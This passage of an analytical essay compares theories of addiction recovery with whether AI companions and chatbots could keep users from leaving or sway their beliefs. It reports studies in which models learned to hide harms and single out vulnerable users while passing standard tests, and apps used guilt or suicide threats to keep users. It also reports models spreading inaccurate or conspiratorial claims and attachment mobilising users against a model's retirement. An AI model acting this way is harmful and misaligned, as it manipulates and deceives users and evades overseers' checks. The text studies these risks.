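In the example with the evenings, a payment of 4 points would make the person stop, but the drug would be the better choice again as soon as the payments ended. Real patients do better than this. *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021) found that paid patients were still doing better than patients in standard care or other therapies up to a year after the payments stopped. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites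 a study in which people with stimulant use disorder who received such payments were less likely to die over a similar period. Perhaps abstinence gave these patients time to find something better to do, or perhaps the habit had weakened.

### Rats that prefer saccharin to cocaine

Animal experiments can control the alternatives much more tightly. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), Serge Ahmed and his colleagues gave rats a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. Most gave up the cocaine. Heyman notes that a rat had about an 85% chance of switching, regardless of how much cocaine it had taken before. According to Heilig and colleagues, later experiments found the same preference for a sweet drink over heroin, methamphetamine and alcohol.

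Ahmed's team suggests that most rats in standard laboratory cages may take cocaine only because they have nothing else to do. If so, decades of experiments in bare cages made cocaine look harder to resist than it is. But a few rats still chose cocaine when they had an alternative. These rats fit poorly with Heyman's view that people who never seem to quit are at the slow end of the same distribution as everyone else.

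### The reply from the disease account

Heilig and colleagues accept most of this evidence but deny that it counts against their view. They write that in addiction research, compulsive use means inflexible, drug-centered behavior that continues despite harm, as when someone with cirrhosis keeps drinking, not a complete inability to stop. They consider addiction a disorder of preferences that makes people overvalue immediate rewards and leaves their preferences unstable, so people who sincerely intend a cigarette to be their last usually smoke again.

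They add that the brain produces both the addiction and the recovery. Family, money and the law can influence a person only through the brain, so evidence that they matter doesn't show that the brain is unimportant. In experiments they cite, changes in monkeys' social rank altered the availability of a type of dopamine receptor, and these changes were associated with differences in the animals' motivation to obtain cocaine. *Decisional incentive sensitivity is linked to contingency management outcome* reports a link, in people who use cocaine, between dopamine signaling, sensitivity to incentives and the results of treatment that pays patients.

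Addiction also takes a different course in different people. Heilig and colleagues think "chronic and relapsing" fits some patients but is wrong for many others. *Free Will, Black Swans and Addiction* (Fenton and Wiers, 2016) describes the clearest severe cases, which are patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, brain damage caused by a lack of thiamine, usually after years of heavy drinking. A patient may decide to quit, forget the decision and accept the next beer. Autopsy studies found the characteristic damage in about 13% of people who had been dependent on alcohol. Fenton and Wiers think such cases and cases with no effect on the brain are both rare, and that most people fall somewhere in between.

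This reply defeats the argument that because people with addictions respond to incentives, addiction can't be a disease. But it makes the disease account much harder to test. If people with the disease can recover without treatment, return to moderate drinking and respond to a $2.50 voucher, few observations could count against the account. Researchers can still test the claim that people with severe addictions will make harmful choices more often than others would in the same circumstances, and will respond less when those circumstances improve.

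### Addiction as deep learning

Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, agrees that addiction changes the brain but points out that learning does too. He thinks addiction results from repeatedly pursuing the same very attractive goal. Desire focuses attention, each repetition strengthens the same connections, and the behavior gradually becomes automatic. Addictive rewards speed this up because the pleasure fades within hours and leaves disappointment or shame, which the person wants to relieve, so they soon repeat the behavior.

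In Lewis's account, addiction doesn't require a drug. He cites a review concluding that compulsive gambling, binge eating and similar problems show nearly the same patterns of brain activity as drug addiction. He thinks falling in love also has much in common with addiction.

Recovery is further learning, in which people build new habits around goals they care about and their brains change again. Lewis's most striking evidence is a study of people who had stopped using heroin, cocaine or alcohol. The volume of gray matter in parts of the brain involved in self-control was normal within six months to a year of abstinence, and above normal in people who had abstained for longer. Fenton and Wiers reply that other studies found recovery in some brain areas and not in others, and that few studies measured people's brains before they became addicted. People who abstain for more than a year may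 have had more gray matter in those areas all along.

### Where the three accounts disagree

The accounts overlap a good deal, and their defenders rarely state predictions that would distinguish one account from another. The last three rows of the table are inferences from the causes given in each account.

| | Choice (Heyman) | Disease (Heilig and colleagues) | Learning (Lewis) |
|---|---|---|---|
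| Why addiction lasts | The drug is the best option at each moment | Changes in the brain make harmful choices more likely | Repetition has created a deep habit |
| Chance of quitting after many years | The same, if circumstances are the same | Lower in severe cases | Lower, because the habit is deeper |
| Effect of a sudden improvement in circumstances | Quick recovery | Quick recovery in mild cases, little in severe ones | Slow recovery, unless reminders of the drug also disappear |
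| Effect when payments for abstinence end | Relapse, unless the alternatives have improved | Relapse in severe cases | Some lasting benefit |

The household surveys support Heyman's view of the effect of time, since the yearly exit rate hardly fell as addictions got longer. He cites an older study of heroin users with the same result. But in the Sydney heroin cohort, recovery stalled after about 11 years, which fits the other two accounts better. All three accounts can explain the soldiers' recovery after Vietnam, because their addictions were short and they left most reminders of heroin behind. The lasting benefit of paid abstinence gives some support to Lewis. A sharper test would be to improve the circumstances of people who had been addicted for many years while they stayed in the same neighborhood with the same friends.

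If Heyman is right, a captivating AI product holds people only while it is better than whatever else they could be doing. But if Lewis is right, it could leave them with a habit that continues after it stops being the better option, even though no drug is involved.

### How six gamers recovered

Surveys and trials reveal little about how a person comes to stop. *Natural recovery and gaming disorder*, the case series from October 2026, offers more detail. Its researchers are following 78 adults in Finland, Slovakia and South Korea: 52 who had sought help for gaming and 26 competitive players without current problems. Twenty-two of the 78 had once had gaming problems, by their own account, and had got over them without proper treatment for gaming. That proportion is not a recovery rate, because many of the other 56 had never reported a problem, and some had recovered with treatment.

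The researchers found six pathways among the 22 and described one person in detail for each:

- **Gaming came to matter less than something else.** Beáta, a Slovak student, left a technical course she disliked for one in art and design. She halved her playing time.
- **Someone with influence stepped in.** Kangmin, a South Korean graduate student, was playing for nearly 12 hours a day when his supervisor told him to start writing his thesis. His friends were also stopping to write theirs.
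- **Self-control grew slowly.** Gabriella, a Finnish woman in her sixties, played up to eight online Mahjong games every morning until she topped the rankings in each. She gave them up one after another until she played only one or two.
- **One event prompted a change.** Lauri, who had already dropped out of one school because of gaming, came close to failing a course at another. He stopped almost entirely.
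- **Treatment for another condition helped.** Gunho's gaming became manageable after he started taking medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.
- **Daily life changed.** Pavol stopped drinking and found work he loved. When his marriage broke down, he went back to gaming until early morning, and then sold his gaming computer.

The pathways overlap. The researchers judged that changed surroundings played a strong part in four of the six cases, which fits Heyman's account. Gabriella is the most important exception for his view, because nothing around her had changed. She thought about the anxiety the rankings caused her and decided to give them up, so she seems to have changed how she weighed her options rather than the options themselves. Lauri's case is similar, because the prospect of another failure made him see one evening's play as part of a pattern that went back years.

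These stories can't show what causes recovery. The researchers chose people who had recovered, so nobody knows how many others kept playing after changing courses or hearing from a worried supervisor. Some of the problems may also have been mild. Three clinicians could not agree whether Lauri had met the criteria for gaming disorder.

### Four conditions for quitting

Taken together, the evidence suggests that people are likely to stop when four things are true:

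1. They notice what the activity is costing them.
2. They want something else.
3. That alternative is within reach.
4. The stimulus does not respond to their attempt to leave.

This is an interpretation of the evidence, and nobody has tested the four together. People can also stop when one of them is missing, for example because someone else removes the drug.

Harm is easy to miss when it builds up slowly. Kangmin did not think he had a problem until his degree was in danger. Satel and Lilienfeld report that patients often describe a shock to their self-image, such as realizing that they had almost robbed someone. They also cite 1969 research that found heroin users spend only a small part of the day high, which leaves them time to think about work, children and whether to quit. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which impairs memory, may have an insight about their addiction and then forget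 it.

Noticing the harm an activity does is little help in stopping if a person has nothing to replace it with. When Gunho gave up games completely for about three weeks, he felt he was rejecting much of his own life, and he went back to playing in moderation. Beáta didn't have to force herself to stop, because she preferred drawing.

The alternative also has to be available. The veterans had families and civilian lives to return to, while a rat in a bare cage has only the lever. Money and education probably help people quit partly because they bring other options. *A Behavioral Economic Characterization of the Impact of the COVID-19 Quarantine* cites a study that linked adolescent marijuana use to having few other sources of enjoyment. Gabriella's bad back and the icy Finnish winter kept her indoors, which made it harder to do anything but play.

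The fourth condition is easy to overlook because almost every study met it. The cocaine did not get better when Ahmed's rats turned to saccharin, and veterans' ignoring heroin did not make it cheaper in American cities. Once Pavol had sold his computer, he could not be reached through the game. Dealers and casinos can tempt a customer back with a discount, but they seldom know when someone is about to leave or why.

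In the example with the evenings, a person whose alternative improves by 4 points will quit, because the alternative is now 1 point better than the drug. If the drug could improve by 2 points that same evening, the person would keep using it. Almost all the recovery data come from people whose drug or game could not improve like this, so we can't tell from the data how many would have stopped if it could.

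## Could an AI system that adapts to its users keep them from stopping?

Unlike heroin, a chatbot can change its replies as soon as a user talks about leaving. The company that runs it can also compare thousands of departures to learn which replies keep people longest. Both abilities could lower the rate at which users quit.

### How much a lower exit rate would matter

The captured share of the population, *C*, depends on the rate *c* at which free people become captured as well as on the exit rate *r*:

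dC/dt = c(1 − C) − rC

The flows balance as before, so *C* settles at *c*/(*c* + *r*). Cocaine addiction's four-year half-life gives *r* = ln 2 / 4 = 0.173 a year, the continuous equivalent of a 16% yearly exit rate. Nobody has measured *c* for an AI system, so the 0.02 in the table is only an illustration.

| Case | *c* | *r* | Long-run captured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.173 | 10% |
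| Capture rate doubles | 0.04 | 0.173 | 19% |
| Exit rate halves | 0.02 | 0.087 | 19% |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.087 | 32% |
| Exit rate falls to nicotine's | 0.02 | 0.023 | 46% |

The long-run captured share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving the exit rate raises it as much as doubling the capture rate. But the effect of a lower exit rate takes years to show. If nobody is captured at the start, the captured share after four years is 5.6% with the full exit rate and 6.5% with half of it. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, so we could learn little about how hard they are to leave from a survey of how many people depend on them today.

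The model assumes that everyone is equally easy to capture, so its higher figures are probably overestimates. Suppose only a fifth of people are susceptible and they become captured at a rate of 0.10 a year, which keeps the population's initial average at 0.02. In the long run, about 7% of the population is then captured. Doubling the capture rate and halving the exit rate raises that share to 14%, compared with 32% when everyone is equally susceptible, and the share cannot exceed 20% whatever the rates.

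The model also assumes that people who have left are as easy to capture as people who were never captured. Former users might have learned to resist, or they might relapse easily, as many heroin users do. In a fixed population almost everyone is eventually captured at least once, so the share captured in the long run depends on how fast former users return. That share would be about 3% if they returned at 0.5% a year, and about 37% if they returned at 10% a year.

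### Hiding the cost

People often quit an activity once they notice the harm it is doing them, so a system could delay quitting by hiding that harm. Training can produce this behavior even if no developer wants it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model toward the replies that had received a thumbs-up, then ran another round.

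Some of the simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and gave it better ratings if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds the model stopped mentioning the harm and began to encourage them. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to go ahead.

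The model could also learn to treat a few users differently. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them from their background information and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but in a setting where the chatbot booked travel, it learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying that failed bookings had gone through.

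The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice. The study therefore can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for hiding how using it harms them. It shows that a system trained on users' approval can learn to identify such people even if they are rare, and that average test scores may not reveal this behavior. A system trained this way would mainly raise the capture rate among susceptible people, which fits the version of the model with a ceiling better than the version in the table.

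### Changing what people want

A person who wants something else more is likely to quit, but an AI system may be able to change what its users want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions that differed in how "relationship-seeking" they were. The most relationship-seeking versions expressed emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

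In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a relationship-seeking version reported more sadness when conversations ended and, at the end of the month, a stronger wish for future AI companionship, each by about 6 points. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version they talked to made no clear difference to this wish a month later.

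Addiction researchers distinguish "wanting" something from "liking" it. A person can want something without liking it much, as Heath's patient did when he kept pressing a button that gave him little pleasure. Kirk and colleagues classify 23.0% of their participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether each measure rose or fell, and random drift alone could put about a quarter of people in each group.

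The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cooler one, one more showed the dependency pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When the conversations were also about emotional and personal matters, the increase was one in 11, or about 9 points. These are sizable effects for a few minutes a day over one month. But wanting more of something is not the same as being dependent on it, and the trial did not test whether people could stop.

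People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking version of the AI, and they liked the most relationship-seeking version less. This limits crude manipulation, but an optimizer that measured people's reactions would settle at the level that produced the most attachment. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to that level. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the trial, Gausen suggests that one reason is that developers train models on people's short-term preferences, which may select for features that appeal at first and do harm later.

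### Crowding out the alternatives

For someone who uses an AI companion because they are lonely, the main alternative is other people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with different personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so some users may have turned to chatbots because they already had little company.

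The trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids this problem and found no crowding out. A month with a relationship-seeking version had no discernible effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. But ten minutes of use a day leaves plenty of time for friends, so the result is weak evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

Interviews give a better idea of how a companion might discourage alternatives. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one student said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. When another participant visited her boyfriend, her companion sent messages asking why she was with someone else. A third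 told her companion she wanted to go out and talk to people. It agreed that this might be good for her, but added that it was always there for her.

Such replies could make a user feel guilty about having other relationships. The study had sixteen volunteers, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted about their companions online, so it can't show how common these replies are or whether they work.

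### Responding to attempts to leave

Some companion apps already use emotional tactics when a user tries to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six popular apps. A language model posed as a user and said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, neediness, hints that the user would miss something, or similar tactics. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used these tactics, so the technology doesn't require them.

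The researchers then tried five of the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds. Their questionnaire answers suggested they stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. Needy and controlling replies also kept people longer, and some people wrote back angrily.

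Staying for an extra 82 seconds is very different from being unable to stop. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing and found that 75.4% of those people repeated that they were leaving. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one and 74 after one that described grabbing the user's arm. An app that uses guilt to lengthen conversations may therefore lose its users sooner.

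The appeal to curiosity did not have this drawback. It kept people longest, yet their average intention to quit was 43, no higher than after a neutral reply. An optimizer that scored replies by whether users came back the next month would tend to stop using guilt and continue appealing to curiosity.

Ending a conversation is also much easier than giving up a companion, and these experiments don't show whether any reply prevents people from leaving for good. In interviews by Chen and Hiniker, one woman had deleted her app after her exams, although the companion's farewell made her hesitate. Another woman's companion said it would kill itself if she left, which frightened her so much that she is wary of ever trying another. But a man who had decided to leave an app called Kindroid went back because its characters seemed so lifelike. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, but this doesn't show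 how often users leave, because the researchers deliberately looked for both current and former users.

Learning to keep people from leaving for good should be harder than learning to prolong a chat, because a person may leave only once, after months of use. Williams and colleagues tried training their model over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to make the model much more harmful. A large company could instead test different versions on its users, as game makers do, and see who is still using the product three months later.

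### When companies changed or withdrew a companion

Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam lost their supply when they came home, and most did not look for a new one for long. Companies have created a roughly similar situation by changing or withdrawing AI systems that people were attached to.

When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) says that some people have had serious mental health crises after such changes. In a milder case, a participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of the risks of AI companionship, complained to a companion that it no longer sent gifts, flowers and poems.

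The best-documented case began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users protested, later under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes people who said they were grieving for a friend and accused OpenAI of cruelty. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying users, then announced that developers would lose access to it in February 2026.

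The evidence isn't enough to support the claim in the Psychiatric Times commentary on chatbot addiction that these users were in withdrawal and "needed their fix". People grieve for friends and pets without being addicted to them, and not everyone who objected was grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which examined reactions in Japanese and English, quotes one person who cried all morning and others who only compared how well the two models performed. People who post about a change are also likely to be those who feel most strongly about it.

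It would be more useful to know what the distressed users did next, but none of these accounts covers a long enough period to show this. If most lost interest in AI companionship within a few months, they would resemble the soldiers, but if they moved to another AI companion, they would be more like people who give up one drug for another.

The protest helped to bring the product back, which has no close parallel in the recovery data. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if neither the model nor the company planned it. But the product's return was temporary, so attachment on this scale was not enough to keep a model in service when its owner wanted to replace it.

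### Why most users may still get away

AI companions are already common, and most people who use them seem to keep other relationships. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% of whom had an AI companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least 26% must have had both, which is nearly four in five of those with a companion. Frequent use is less common, at least among adults. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before the trial, but only 4% had done so daily.

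Ordinary use also seems to produce little dependence in the short run. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in a trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups.

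After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and hardly changed over the four weeks, so most people did little more than the study required. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month more dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, so their dependence may have caused the longer use. Those who were most dependent at first tended to have lower scores by the end, but unusually high scores tend to fall when measured again anyway.

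In a trial of ChatGPT, the design intended to be the most engaging did not produce the most dependence. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, but for a given amount of use, those with the engaging voice were less dependent than those with text. The trial compared designs and had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much dependence ChatGPT causes overall.

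*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is good evidence against treating every companion as unusually addictive, though it can't rule out a strong effect on a few people.

People also get bored. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot lost much of their advantage within a month, while people came to like the emotionally cooler ones more. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run. A system that adapted to each person might prevent boredom, but in the trial, a simple form of adaptation, giving the chatbot access to a user's earlier conversations, had no effect on how engaging people found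 it and little effect on attachment.

Competition gives users alternatives. A rival company could attract people with a companion that is easy to leave, or with a plain assistant that does the tasks they need done. But someone who switches from one companion to another may still be dependent. If companies compete mainly on how long they hold people's attention, switching could make the dependence worse.

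Regulators can limit some of the tactics that make leaving difficult. Chen and Hiniker describe how Match Group, which runs dating services, used notices of supposed romantic interest to sell subscriptions. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a permanent order that restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. Legislators have also begun to write rules for companion chatbots. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) cites two American laws, SB 243 and Article 47. These interventions are more likely to stop an obvious tactic, such as a threat of suicide, than a gradual change in what someone wants. They may also come late, because a low exit rate takes years to noticeably increase the number of dependent people.

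Another AI system could help a person leave an AI companion. It could track how much time and money they spend on it, suggest other activities, or filter out messages meant to make them stay. Chatbots already do some of this. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, about 15% of the text chatbot's messages suggested social activities and 23% reminded users of the value of human connection. Even so, Fang and colleagues found more dependence with text than with voice for the same amount of use, so such messages may not be enough. Users would also have to want the help. According to the Psychiatric Times commentary, ChatGPT users were furious about features meant to reduce dependence.

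### How many users have stopped so far

No published study appears to have followed people dependent on AI to see how many recovered. The 2025 Psychiatric Times commentary argued that it was much too early to create a diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Without an agreed diagnosis, researchers can't define remission in the usual way.

The closest available figure is for ordinary use. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed twice, 108 (25%) had stopped using it after about a year. That is faster than the 16% a year for cocaine dependence, but most people who use Character.AI are probably not dependent on it.

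The 25% could also be too low for users in general, because the study included only people who had used the service for more than a month and so missed those who tried it and quickly lost interest. It could be too high because heavy users were less likely to stop, and the heaviest users were less likely to answer the second survey. Each additional unit of intensity at the start nearly doubled the odds that a person would still be using chatbots a year later. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 108 had given up Character.AI or all chatbots. If they had given up only Character.AI, some may have switched to a competitor.

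Heavy users are more likely to stay, as one would expect if dependence made people less likely to leave, but people also keep using products they simply enjoy. The exit rate among dependent users could be well below 25% a year, and no measurement so far rules out a rate as low as the one for quitting nicotine.

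## Can AI change beliefs and decisions without creating dependence?

How quickly people quit a chatbot matters to a manipulator only if the manipulation requires them to keep using it. Someone who picks up a false belief in a single conversation has no craving to resist and may never open the app again.

The pressures that end addictions may not arise for such a person. People tend to quit a drug when they notice the harm it is doing them and want something else. A person who is wrong about a candidate or a pension fund thinks they are right, so they see no harm and don't want to change their mind. But a belief can fade without any effort to drop it, because people forget old arguments and hear new ones.

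Recovery can also come too late. Nobody can take back a vote, and money sent to a fraudster is often gone within hours. If a manipulator needs only one such act, success depends on how many people the system can sway that day, and hardly at all on whether they still agree a month later.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment on AI persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points closer to the model's position, compared with no persuasion.

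Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the person's own moral values, did worse than this basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. This counts against the idea that AI persuades mainly by finding each person's weaknesses, but the models had only a few facts about each participant, far fewer than an AI companion would gather in months of conversation.

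The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the one with the highest score was sent. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for freely available models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. It made one small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

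The AI tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. When the researchers asked a newer version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

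Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. If that trend held, a thousandfold increase would add about five. Training methods mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

### AI against expert persuaders

Early studies compared AI with ordinary internet users, a low standard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared it with people with much better credentials, including the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

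The AI models were still more persuasive, moving opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for canvassers and 8.3 for debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Afterward, these debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

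The advantage came mostly from speed. The AI models sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI seems to have won by saying more, with little sign that it understood people better. Manipulators would still have this advantage, because they have no reason to slow the system down.

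Participants were poor at spotting false claims. They were about equally likely to feel that a persuader had lied whether the persuader made many false claims or few. People who don't notice that they have been misled have little reason to reconsider.

### How long the effects last

Most of AI's effect on political opinions fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their 2026 experiments again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

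These results suggest that people lose most of a new opinion within weeks but keep a small part of it much longer. If the effect faded at a constant rate, with 42% surviving each month, just over 1% would be left after five months, yet about 14% of AI's effect remained after a typical gap of ten months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

An earlier experiment found a more durable change. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect had not faded after two months. However, the AI was arguing against theories that were mostly false, and people may have kept encountering evidence that supported its arguments. Evidence would not reinforce a new false belief in the same way.

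Fading also matters less if people return to the chatbot. Suppose each conversation moves someone's opinion 10 points, 40% of any shift survives a month, and the effects add up. With one conversation a month, the person would eventually be about 7 points above their original opinion just before each conversation and about 17 points above it just after. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. People might tire of the arguments, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

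### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

An AI system can also create false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects and rarely refused to argue for a conspiracy.

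On average, the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. Large changes were more common when it argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. People found the chatbot more collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy, and their trust in AI rose more.

These beliefs were easy to correct. The researchers told the misled participants what had happened and used a second conversation to rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, though, nobody would know whom to correct. Because participants heard the correction straight away, the study can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

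Developers can reduce the danger. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But these safeguards offer little protection against someone who runs their own model without them.

### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort, so several experiments in 2026 measured people's actions instead. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions, which people signed with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

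The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The chatbot was mostly getting people to act on views they already held, which is not control against their considered interests. But a manipulator could still gain a lot by influencing which of their many views people act on.

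In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, professional fundraisers and an AI model each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI model raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral conversation did, and the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, though the charity had kept the earlier donations.

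Steering people between products may be easier still. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine placed these near the top of its results, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot tried to persuade them to. Labeling the books as sponsored made no clear difference. A chatbot told to hide its intent was less effective, at 40.7%, but only about one person in seven noticed any bias.

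The readers cared little about the choice, since about two-thirds of them swapped their book for a dollar. When the researchers explained which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Most who had wanted their book still did, either because they liked it or because they saw no reason to reconsider a small decision.

Akbulut and colleagues tested higher-stakes topics with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial experiments, people divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. People who talked to Gemini 3 Pro were more likely to switch which fund they favored and to stake money than people who read cards favoring one fund. In similar experiments on health supplements, the model changed some people's preferences but had no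 clear effect on what they did.

The same study casts doubt on how much manipulative tactics add to persuasion. In conversations about public policy, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. It was about equally persuasive in both cases. The tactics did help on some measures in the finance and health experiments.

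### Games with a secret to keep

Giving away a secret is a decision that later recovery cannot undo. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute had 16,000 people play games that gave them an incentive not to share secret information if their partner was an AI. In a talk about the work, Gausen called the AI systems superhuman at extracting such information.

The talk gives no scores for AI or human players, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The result may also depend as much on disguise as on persuasion. If players had a reason to keep quiet only with an AI, a system could win by passing as a person, without talking anyone into acting against their own interests.

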